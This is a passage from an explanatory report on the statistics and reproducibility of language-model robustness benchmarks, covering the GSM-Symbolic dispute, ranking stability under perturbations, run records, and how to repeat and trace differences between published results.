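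The choice of benchmarks is a fourth source of variation when a claim is about benchmarks in general. Romanou and colleagues estimated it by repeatedly drawing six benchmarks at random, with replacement, from their six and recalculating the drop each time. GPT-5's word-level drop was 9.32 points (95% interval 4.08 to 17.22), and Claude's drop was 6.49 points (4.22 to 10.12). Six benchmarks are too few for precise intervals, and these intervals don't include run-to-run noise as a separate source. Still, they show that a drop reported to two decimal places may be uncertain by several points.

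### How many perturbations are enough

Lior, Habba and colleagues (2025), in *ReliableEval*, offer a method for choosing the number of shared variants, such as different instructions or answer layouts. The team first chooses a margin of error and an acceptable risk of exceeding it. Lior and colleagues suggest 0.01, or 1 percentage point, and 10%. The rest works as follows:

1. The team lists the ways in which the prompt may vary. For multiple-choice tests, Lior and colleagues varied the instructions, the order of the options, their labels, and the separators between them.
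2. It runs a reference model on 100 randomly chosen variants and treats the mean and variance of those 100 scores as the true values.
3. It takes many random subsets of each size from those 100 and calculates how far each subset's mean and variance fall from the true values.
4. It picks the smallest size at which 95% of the subsets fall within the margin, then tests every model on that many variants and reports the whole spread of scores.

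The number of variants needed depends mainly on how much the score varies across them. For a margin of error of 1 point, a standard calculation gives 16 variants if the scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, and 62 if they have a standard deviation of 4. Lior and colleagues found that the number needed differed between models and between benchmarks.

The reference runs can be expensive. They cost $420 for Llama 3.3 70B and $60 to $100 for each of the other four large models in the study. The much smaller Llama 3.1 8B needed at least as many variants as the 70B model, so a team could use a cheap model to get a safe estimate of how many variants a larger one needs. That result comes from one pair of related models and three benchmarks.

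A subset of 60 out of 100 variants contains most of the full set, so its mean is bound to be close to the full set's mean. With a standard deviation of 4 points, the method would therefore recommend about 39 variants instead of 62. The method guarantees a close estimate of the mean, but its margin of 0.01 is too wide to do the same for the variance. On a scale from 0 to 1, a standard deviation of 4 points is a variance of only 0.0016, so even an estimate of zero would fall within the margin.

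It also mixes run-to-run noise with the effect of the prompt, because GPT-4o ran at temperature 1, and it doesn't account for the number of questions. GPQA-Diamond, one of the benchmarks, has 198 questions, so a model that scores 50% has a margin of error of about 7 points for new questions of the same kind, even if the team tests every possible prompt.

### The GSM-Symbolic dispute

All of these issues came up in an argument about whether language models can reason. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and filled each one 50 times with new names and numbers, which gave 50 test sets of 100 questions. They tested 25 models, almost all with greedy decoding, and compared the scores on the new sets with the score on the original 100. The table gives some of the results. The intervals in the third column are calculated from the original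 scores with Wilson's formula, which works better than the usual formula near 0% and 100%.

| Model | Original 100 questions | 95% interval for original score | Mean of 50 new sets | Standard deviation across sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 42% | 33–52% | 30.5% | 3.5 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 74% | 65–82% | 74.6% | 2.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87% | 79–92% | 79.1% | 3.0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88% | 80–93% | 82.1% | 3.4 |
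| GPT-4o | 95% | 89–98% | 94.9% | 1.9 |
| o1-preview | 96% | 90–98% | 92.7% | 1.8 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues reported that scores varied between question sets that differed only in names and numbers, by more than 12 points for Gemma 2 9B. For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original questions was above the centre of the scores on the new sets. They hypothesized that the models can't reason logically and instead reproduce solution steps from their training data. They also mentioned that some of the original questions might have leaked into that data.

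*Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov, ICLR Blogposts) uses the paper as a case study and objects that the variation between sets is what we would expect from chance. A model with a 79% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly would have a standard deviation of about 4 points, which is more than Gemma's 3.0. Even with a standard deviation of 3.0, the best and worst of 50 sets would typically be about 13 points apart.

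Their second objection was to Mirzadeh and colleagues' significance test, a one-sample t-test of whether the mean of the 50 new scores differs from a fixed number. For Phi-3.5-mini, the mean of 82.1% has a standard error of only 0.5 points, so the 5.9-point gap to 88% looks very large. But the 88% is also an estimate, from a sample of just 100 questions, and has a standard error of about 3.2 points. A test that accounts for both standard errors gives a p-value of about 0.07. Generating more variants hardly helps, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the score on the clean questions.

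Ivanova and colleagues also found that the new questions might be harder. In the paper's example template, the original total was 62 toys, but the new totals ranged from 100 to 500. They estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three sums right 82.1% of the time with the published ranges and 86.6% with ranges closer to the original. That 4.5-point difference is more than half the size of the model's overall drop. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, the difference was only 0.8 points. These estimates cover only one template, so they can't show how common the problem is.

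Mirzadeh and colleagues replied in an appendix to a later version. They stated the assumptions behind their test and accepted that their results would not be significant under Ivanova and colleagues' assumptions, but wrote that extensive statistical testing would not add much to the paper's main focus. This reply is hard to accept because the one-sample test can show only that the new sets were harder for a model than those exact 100 questions. To claim that the model does worse on new versions in general, they also need to account for luck in its score on the original questions.

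The agreement among 21 models is weaker evidence than it looks because every model answered the same 100 original questions. If those questions happened to be slightly easy, every model's score would appear to drop on the new sets. In the results table, five base models also have exactly the same means and standard deviations on the new sets as their instruction-tuned versions, so some rows are probably duplicates.

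### The 2026 re-evaluation

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran the test on 20 of the open-weight models and analyzed the answers with a mixed model. In simplified form, this is:

log-odds of a right answer = overall level + level of this template + effect of being a new version

The odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one, and taking the logarithm makes the effects additive. The second term gives each template its own difficulty, so right answers to 50 versions of an easy question don't count as 50 independent successes. The third term measures how much worse (or better) a model does on new versions than on the original of the same template. This works like a paired test, with 50 new versions for each original.

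To find out how much the third term depended on the choice of questions, they drew 100 templates at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, and refitted the statistical model. They did this 2,000 times for each language model. They considered the effect significant if nearly all the estimates fell on the same side of zero.

Eight of the 20 models showed a significant effect. This count is not corrected for running 20 tests, which would produce about one false positive on average. It also depends somewhat on the method, since an earlier analysis that fitted each model once flagged two more. Phi-3.5-mini is among the eight, although the simpler calculation above gave it a p-value of 0.07. The results may differ because the mixed model links each new version to its original.

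Długosz and colleagues then tested these eight models with four other prompt formats. Two asked for answers in ordinary language, one of them under fixed headings, and two asked for a short Python program that a computer then ran. For five models, the effect was no longer significant under any of the four formats. It remained significant under at least one format for Phi-2, Gemma 2B and Phi-3.5-mini. For Phi-3.5-mini, it was significant under only one, with a p-value of 0.0495.

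This is good evidence that the drop depends on the prompt, but a drop can lose significance while hardly changing in size, as when its p-value rises from 0.04 to 0.06. The eight models were also chosen because they showed a large drop in the first test, so some of them would probably have shown a smaller one in any repeat. For Llama 3 8B, the two ordinary-language formats greatly lowered accuracy and produced many empty answers, and a model that returns nothing for both versions of a question can't show a drop on that question. Długosz and colleagues didn't try the new formats on the other 12 models, some of which might then have shown a significant drop.

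They also tested the concern about larger numbers. The share of numbers below a given size differed by up to 12 percentage points between the original and new questions. They present this as contradicting Mirzadeh and colleagues, who had written that the range didn't increase significantly, but that statement was based on digit counts in the answers, while the new test covered numbers in the questions. When the mixed model also accounted for the size of the numbers, the effect was no longer significant for four of the eight language models under the original prompt. When the language models were asked to write programs, larger numbers no longer reduced their accuracy, which suggests that arithmetic errors caused part of the drop.

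Some small models from 2023 and 2024 did worse on the new versions under the original prompt, for reasons that probably differ between models, but the evidence does not support the broader claim that models do worse whenever the names and numbers change. For Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B, Długosz and colleagues found no explanation except patterns learned from the training data, which is close to the original hypothesis. The results don't show that the 12 other models are robust, because a test with 100 clean answers would often miss a drop of a few points. All 20 models have fewer than 30 billion parameters, so the re-evaluation gives little information about larger ones.

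It also left out the strongest result in the original paper. Mirzadeh and colleagues added an irrelevant remark to each question, such as a note that five of the kiwis were smaller than average. GPT-4o's score fell from 95% to 63.1% and o1-preview's from 96% to 77.4%, far more than chance could explain. Such errors may not show an inability to reason, though, since a reader might reasonably assume that a remark in a school problem matters.

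### Do perturbations change which model is best?

Many people read benchmark scores only to see which model comes first. Romanou and colleagues report that a single perturbation changes the ranking of models in 63% of cases. By contrast, *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) describes rankings as "largely preserved" under paraphrase, even though scores fall. The difference could come from the type of perturbation, how close the models' scores are, or what counts as a change in ranking.

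The type of perturbation explains some of it. The table gives the average rank correlation between the clean and perturbed rankings of Brittlebench's six open-weight models, where 1 means both rankings have the same order.

| Perturbation | No solved examples in prompt | With solved examples |
|---|---|---|
| Spaces around punctuation | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Free rewrite | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| New vocabulary | 0.87 | 0.93 |
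| New sentence structure | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| Typos | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| Quotation marks around prompt | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Newlines around prompt | 0.63 | 0.74 |

Padding prompts with quotation marks or newlines changes model rankings much more than paraphrasing does. But the type of perturbation can't be the whole explanation, because paraphrasing also changes Brittlebench's rankings noticeably.

Whether a ranking counts as changed depends on the definition. Brittlebench's 63% includes any change in the order of the six models, however small. If two neighbours swap places, the Spearman correlation between the rankings is still 0.94, so the same result could be reported as a changed ranking or a largely preserved one. In the paraphrase study, which covers 34 models, ten separate swaps between neighbours would leave the correlation at 0.997, but the ranking would still count as changed under Brittlebench's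 definition.

Tran instead describes the 63% as the rate at which a perturbation reverses the order of two models, but the current version of Brittlebench doesn't support this reading. A rate above 50% would also be extraordinary, because the clean ranking of two models would then predict their order under perturbation less accurately than a coin toss.

The models that swap places are those with similar clean scores. Averaged over six benchmarks, the clean scores of the three Qwen models are about 3 points apart, and those of the two Llama 70B models are 1.7 points apart. The other neighbours in the ranking are separated by 9 and 21 points. When the models are ranked by average score with no solved examples, nine of the 15 perturbations leave the order unchanged. Each of the other six swaps one pair of neighbours no more than about 3 points apart. The 63% is higher because it comes from rankings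 on individual benchmarks, where scores are noisier.

A large drop in scores doesn't necessarily change how the models rank. Typos lowered each of the six models' scores by 7 to 9 points, and the ranking by average score stayed the same. Paraphrasing hardly affected most of the models but raised Llama 3.1 70B's score by about 2 points, which was enough to put it ahead of Llama 3.3 70B.

Neither study's result shows how often the order would change without perturbations. Suppose two models are truly 1 point apart, and each score has a run-to-run standard deviation of 1 point. Two runs of the same test would then rank them differently about 36% of the time. With two such pairs, the chance that at least one pair changes order is about 60%, close to Brittlebench's figure. Greedy runs of open-weight models are probably less noisy than this, so perturbations may well cause most of the changes that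 Romanou and colleagues found, but only repeated runs without perturbations could confirm this.

A team can compare two models without using the ranking. Both models answer the same perturbed questions, so McNemar's test applies, with the second model's answers in place of the second run. If the confidence interval for the difference between the models includes zero, the paper should list them as tied.

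## Recording a run and repeating someone else's

A second team can repeat a robustness test only if the first team recorded how it was run. This run record is a published list of the versions, settings, inputs and outputs. If the repeat gives a different result, the two teams can compare their records and test whether each difference affects the result.

### A filled-in run record

Team B, which reported a 9-point drop from typos, could have published the invented record below. SHA-256 is a common way to calculate a checksum, and the table gives only the first and last characters of each checksum. A commit identifies one exact version of a program's code.

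| Field | Entry | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Input file | `typos_b.jsonl`, 1,000 questions in clean and changed form, SHA-256 `4be1…90c7` | Someone corrects a question later, and two teams test different text under one file name |
| Item selection | The first 1,000 questions in the benchmark's test file | Another team picks an easier subset |
| Generator | `swap_typos` 1.4.2, commit `7d03e1a`; swaps two neighbouring letters in 30% of words | "Typos" means a different edit or rate to each team |
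| Seed | Base seed 11, combined with each question's identifier | Nobody can regenerate the same typos |
| Model | `model-x-2026-03-05`, through the developer's own API | An alias or gateway leads to another model |
| Dates | May 4, 2026, 09:10 to 13:40 UTC; endpoint test before and after, p = 0.41 | An update or outage looks like a loss of robustness |
| Prompt template | `mcq.txt`, SHA-256 `c20a…71fe`; no system message, no solved examples | Another team sends the same questions with different instructions |
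| Sampling settings | Temperature 0.7, top-p 0.95, limit of 1,024 tokens; provider accepts no seed and has no reasoning setting | Differences in sampling look like differences in robustness |
| Attack budget | One changed version per question, one response to each version; new attempt only after a network error | Readers mistake a best-of-K result for a one-shot result |
| Scorer | `extract.py`, commit `e91b44c`; takes the letter right after "Answer:"; no answer counts as wrong | Changes in format count as wrong answers |
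| Harness | lm-evaluation-harness at a stated commit, in a container with a stated checksum | A library update changes the prompts or scores |
| Item-level outputs | `outputs_b.jsonl`, 2,000 rows with full text, extracted answer, result and token counts, SHA-256 `08d5…b3a2` | Nobody can rescore the answers or count the flips |
| Purpose | Final run, after three debugging runs on 20 other questions | Readers mistake the best of several runs for the only one |

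The container in the harness row is a packaged copy of the software with all the libraries it needs. The record should be a structured file so that a second team can use a script to list every difference between two runs.

File names and version numbers alone don't reliably show whether a file has changed, because people forget to update them. A checksum changes whenever anyone edits the file, even by one space. A checksum can't restore a lost file, so the team also needs to deposit the files somewhere permanent.

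The budget entry mentions network errors because retries can distort a score. Suppose a harness resends a question whenever it can't find an answer in the output. If typos make the model's answers messier, the questions with typos get more retries than the clean ones, and the measured drop in score shrinks.

Item-level outputs are probably the most useful part of a run's record. With them, other researchers can apply a new scoring rule, count the flips or run McNemar's test without querying the model. They also take up little space, since 2,000 responses of 500 tokens each come to about 4 megabytes of text. NAAIMES recommends also keeping the full logs of any model used as a judge, and labelling each log as from a debugging, development or final run.

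Such labels help with a problem that Timoneda and Vallejo Vera describe. Researchers don't usually report every prompt they tried, which leaves room for honest mistakes and for selective reporting. Readers can use a count of earlier runs to see how many chances the team had to get a good result, though the count doesn't prevent either problem.

A test that searches for failures needs a few more entries in its record. Chouldechova and colleagues define such a test by its criteria for success, the population of requests it represents, and its conditions, including whether developers built the attack on the model under test or on another model. Researchers also choose how to combine individual results into a success rate. Published definitions of this rate are often ambiguous, and the released code often lacks the calculation, so the record should include the function that produced the rate.

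A team can repeat a precisely defined test exactly and still learn nothing about safety if the definition is a bad one. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine, for example, a test that counts a response as undesirable if it contains the word "hibiscus".

### What existing projects publish

Brittlebench's code is a wrapper around the lm-evaluation-harness. For any text benchmark that the harness already supports, the wrapper applies the chosen perturbations, then uses the benchmark's existing prompt and scoring configuration. A second team therefore doesn't have to rebuild the prompt and scoring from a description, but it needs the same version of the harness. The paper's reproducibility statement doesn't include the version number, although the code repository may.

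Romanou and colleagues identify GPT-5 by a dated snapshot, `gpt-5-2025-08-07`. For Claude Opus 4.5, their footnote cites only the system card, the developer's report on the model, which identifies the version they called less exactly.

They also report how much GPU time their runs took, which helps readers decide whether to repeat one. Each run of an open-weight model took about 5 to 15 minutes on a single NVIDIA H200 GPU, and together they took about 300 GPU-hours. For example, checking the paper's conflicting padding results for Llama 3.1 8B would take 12 runs (one clean and one padded for each of the six benchmarks), or one to three hours on one GPU.

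perturber goes further in automating the check. One command, `python eval/run_all.py`, repeats the tool's own evaluation and writes each set of results to a file that other programs can read. A separate document matches each claim in the paper to the file that supports it. Most stages run no model, so the developers can repeat them after every change to the code. Only the stage that checks meaning needs a judge and an embedding model, and it reports which of them were available.

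Tran writes that the command regenerates every number in the evaluation section. That section also mentions the flips on ARC-Challenge, but the list of the command's outputs doesn't include them. The flips come from a larger study that Tran plans to publish separately, so readers will need that study's outputs to check them.

*JailbreakBench* (2024) archives the inputs produced by attacks on safety training to provide a stable basis for comparison. According to Robey's chapter on the benchmark, the saved material includes prompts, responses, verdicts, and metadata with the evaluation date. Another team can therefore apply a better judge to the old responses without running the attacks again. The record should also show whether the model ran locally or through a hosted service.

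### Standards and whom they bind

The NAAIMES guidance, published in July 2026, is the most specific of the recent standards. It tells evaluators to keep full logs and to record the model version, provider, code commit, sampling settings, prompt templates and scoring configuration. It recommends numbering versions of the evaluation itself, so that a major design change gets a new first digit and a bug fix changes only the last. It also treats preregistration as best practice, which here means the team writes and approves its experiment plan and a draft report before getting access to the model.

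This list is a good start for a robustness test, but it has no entry for a perturbation generator or its seed. The document also excludes adversarial testing, so it gives no advice on recording an attack budget. NAAIMES also leaves open what evaluators with few resources should do first. For a robustness test, they should save the changed inputs and the item-level outputs, because these may be impossible to recreate later, whereas a team can often work out a forgotten library version from other evidence.

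This guidance is voluntary, as is the draft AI 800-2, which NIST released in January 2026. The draft's three parts cover choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analyzing and reporting the results. The NAAIMES document still linked to the draft version in July.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice comes closer to a legal requirement. According to NAAIMES, an appendix to its safety and security chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate reproducibility, along with internal and external validity. Signing is voluntary, but developers who sign can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code places no duty on a university team that publishes its own benchmark.

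Academic authors are more likely to encounter a conference checklist. NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, rejects submissions that omit its checklist of questions about code, data, experimental settings and error bars. Authors may answer "no" if they give a reason, so the checklist can show that a record is missing without requiring them to publish it. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera propose broader disclosure for political and social science, covering code, prompts, the codebooks that define each label, training data and trained models. Their standards would bind authors only if journals adopted them.

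### How often the details are missing

In the review of software-engineering papers mentioned earlier, only about 47 of the 286 papers gave the exact model version. Anyone repeating the work in one of the others would have to guess the version or ask the authors.

Safety tests have a similar problem with the choice of prompts. Beyer and colleagues list evaluations that used only 40, 50, 100 or 159 prompts from larger collections. In many cases, the selected prompts and the reasons for choosing them were poorly documented or not documented at all. A second team that draws its own 50 prompts may get a different success rate even if everything else matches.

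Counts of successful repeats are harder to find. Raff tried to re-implement 255 machine-learning papers without their authors' code and succeeded with 63.5%. Those papers predate today's language models, and the figure measures how well authors described their methods, so it can't serve as an estimate for robustness benchmarks. The evidence on robustness results is mostly individual cases, such as the re-evaluation of GSM-Symbolic, which found a significant drop for 8 of 20 models.

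### Repeating a result

A team that wants to repeat a published result should start with the parts that ought to match exactly and add one source of variation at a time:

1. Decide how close the results must be, before running anything.
2. Run the original scorer on the saved outputs, then score the same outputs with the second team's own scorer.
3. Send the saved inputs to the model again under the original settings.
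4. Regenerate the inputs with the original generator and seed, and compare the files. Then draw new inputs with a new seed and test those.
5. Replace one remaining component of the original test at a time with the second team's version.

How closely a repeated run should match the original depends on the step. A rule-based scorer should reproduce every verdict on the saved outputs, and a rule-based generator should reproduce every character of the inputs. If either fails to do so, the record is incomplete or the software has changed, and there is no need to look for a cause in the model yet.

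A new run needs some allowance for noise. Suppose that two runs on the same text give different results on 6% of questions, as in the earlier example. With 1,000 questions, that is 60 flips, and their net effect has a standard deviation of √60, or about 7.7 answers, which is 0.77 points. The drop involves two scores, each of which can change, so:

standard deviation of the change in the drop = 0.77 × √2 = 1.1 points

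About 95% of repeats should therefore fall within 2.1 points of the original drop. Repeats with new typos need a wider margin, about 2.6 points if 12% of results on the changed questions differ between two draws of typos. If the first team published several runs, the second should also do several and compare the averages and spreads, in line with the standard Timoneda and Vallejo Vera propose.

The second step is easy to skip because it seems certain to succeed. *Exploring Variation of Results from Different Experimental Conditions* (Popović, Arvan and colleagues, 2023) shows why it is worth doing. Two teams repeated earlier work on text simplification, in which a model rewrites sentences in plainer language. They used the original study's script to calculate BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely the output matches a person's version. The table gives the results for one of the models.

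| What the teams scored | One team | The other team |
|---|---|---|
| The authors' saved outputs | 85.60 | 84.51 |
| New outputs from the authors' trained model | 86.61 | 86.53 |

The published score was 84.51. Both teams scored about 2 points higher when they ran the trained model again, but for different reasons. The first team gained 1.09 of those points just by rescoring the old outputs. When the second team rescored the old outputs, it got exactly the published score, so its whole difference came with the new outputs.

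Popović and colleagues attributed the scoring difference to software dependencies and the computing environment, but didn't investigate it further. A second score, SARI, was 30.65 for the saved outputs in all three cases, so only one of the two calculations had changed. If the first team had run the model without first rescoring the saved outputs, it would have attributed the full 2.1 points to the model's output.

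The original code also relied on outdated libraries, and one of the teams never managed to install them all. The repository contained processed data but not the scripts that had produced it. Popović and colleagues conclude that in many cases only a fully containerised re-run can guarantee nearly identical scores. Their study used small translation-style models and did not test robustness, but a robustness harness relies on libraries in much the same way.

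### Tracing the six-point gap

Suppose that Team A, which reported a drop of 3 points, tries to repeat Team B's drop of 9. It has Team B's record and sets a tolerance of 2 points for new runs. The two teams' records differ in the typo rate and the scorer. Team A adds typos to 10% of words, while Team B adds them to 30%, and only Team A's scorer accepts a letter in brackets. For simplicity, the clean score is 80% at every step.

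| Test | Score on changed questions | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| Team B's saved outputs, Team B's scorer | 71% | 9 |
| Team B's saved outputs, Team A's scorer | 72% | 8 |
| Team B's saved inputs in a new run, Team A's scorer | 73% | 7 |
| New inputs with typos in 10% of words, Team A's scorer | 77% | 3 |

The first row matches the published result exactly, so Team B's record is good enough to follow. In the second row, Team A's scorer extracts ten more correct answers from the same text. Team B's rule missed these answers, which include "Answer: (B)". Answer extraction therefore accounts for 1 point of the gap.

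The new run lowers the drop by another point, which is within the tolerance. Team A doesn't have to explain this change, but it hasn't ruled out other differences, because noise could hide a small effect of the serving software. Replacing each single run with the average of four would halve the margin.

Team A then regenerates Team B's inputs with the original seed and gets an identical file, so the generator works as described. Finally, Team A lowers the typo rate, which reduces the drop from 7 points to 3, so the typo rate accounts for 4 of the 6 points. If 12% of results differ between the two sets of changed questions, this estimate has a margin of error of about 2 points either way.

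The split between typo rate and extraction depends on the order of the swaps. Because Team A saved its outputs, it can score both of its new runs with both scorers at no extra cost:

| Typo rate | Drop with Team B's scorer | Drop with Team A's scorer |
|---|---|---|
| 30% of words | 8 | 7 |
| 10% of words | 3 | 3 |

If Team A changes the scorer first, the scorer accounts for 1 point and the typo rate for 4. If it changes the typo rate first, the typo rate accounts for all 5 points and the scorer for none. Both calculations are correct, because the scorer matters only when there are many typos. With few typos, the model answers in the expected format, and the strict rule misses nothing that the other scorer would catch.

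It is best to publish all four drops. This becomes impractical when many components differ, since five components make 32 combinations. In that case, a team can swap each component on its own, starting from the original test each time, and then try combinations of only those that had a clear effect.

In this example, both teams measured their own tests correctly. Their results are more useful together than alone because they support the claim that the model loses about 3 points when typos affect a tenth of the words and 7 to 9 points when they affect nearly a third.

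### Reasons for withholding material

Some teams have good reasons not to publish everything. Inputs that defeat a model's safety training could help people misuse it, and the responses may contain harmful instructions. JailbreakBench's developers publish anyway and require open release from those who submit attacks. A more cautious team can give the files only to researchers who apply and agree to conditions on their use. It can still publish the rest of the record and the verdict for each item, which lets anyone recalculate the success rate, but outsiders can't check the judge without the response text. A typo test on school science questions rarely carries a risk of misuse.

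Leakage is a concern for both kinds of test. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) accepts that open release helps reproducibility but warns that developers can train models on open prompts and optimize them against open judges. Scores then rise without the models becoming more robust. This can happen even if nobody trains on the exact test prompts, because, as Beyer and colleagues point out, a model trained to resist attacks on one collection of prompts will look more robust on similar ones.

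They recommend separate sets for training and evaluation, with new held-out questions at regular intervals, such as every quarter. Changing the questions makes old and new scores harder to compare, so the organiser should also run the same unchanged open-weight reference model on each new set.

An organiser can also keep all the questions private and run the tests itself. NIST has begun such a program, AITE, which uses blind test data and will first evaluate large models that handle both images and text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Private questions protect against leakage, but readers have to trust the organiser to find spoiled items and scoring errors. Releasing each set once it is no longer in use would let others check the old results.

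A team that can't publish a file yet can at least publish the file's checksum, as an organiser can with held-out draws. The checksum doesn't show whether the questions were good.

Licences can prevent a team from sharing a file even when the content is harmless, as with the persona perturbation that Tran left out of the public release. The team may still be able to publish a script that builds the changed questions from the licensed source, and the checksum of the correct result. Other researchers can then get the source under its licence, run the script and check that they have rebuilt the same file.

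Cost is the weakest reason for publishing less, because storage is cheap, but it is a better reason for running fewer questions. Beyer and colleagues argue that running fewer questions saves less than it seems to, since a team that tests its method on an unusual subset forces later researchers to run every competing method on that subset too. They propose that each new dataset include a small, fixed development split for quick experiments, alongside the full set, which researchers would use for their main claims.

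A split of 50 questions has a margin of error of about 14 points either way at a score of 50%. It is large enough to catch a broken template but far too small to measure a 3-point drop. Beyer and colleagues recognise the risk that reviewers may come to accept results from the small split, so they want the benchmark's documentation to state which conclusions each set can support.

The right size for the development split depends on how much tuning the team does. As a starting point, NAAIMES suggests using 70 to 80% of the items to tune prompts and settings and the remaining 20 to 30% for the final result. With 1,000 questions, that would leave 200 to 300 for measuring the drop. NAAIMES adds that the absolute number of tuning items matters more than the percentage. A robustness team that uses the developer's recommended settings has little to tune, so it can set aside perhaps 50 questions for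 debugging and keep the other 950 for measurement.
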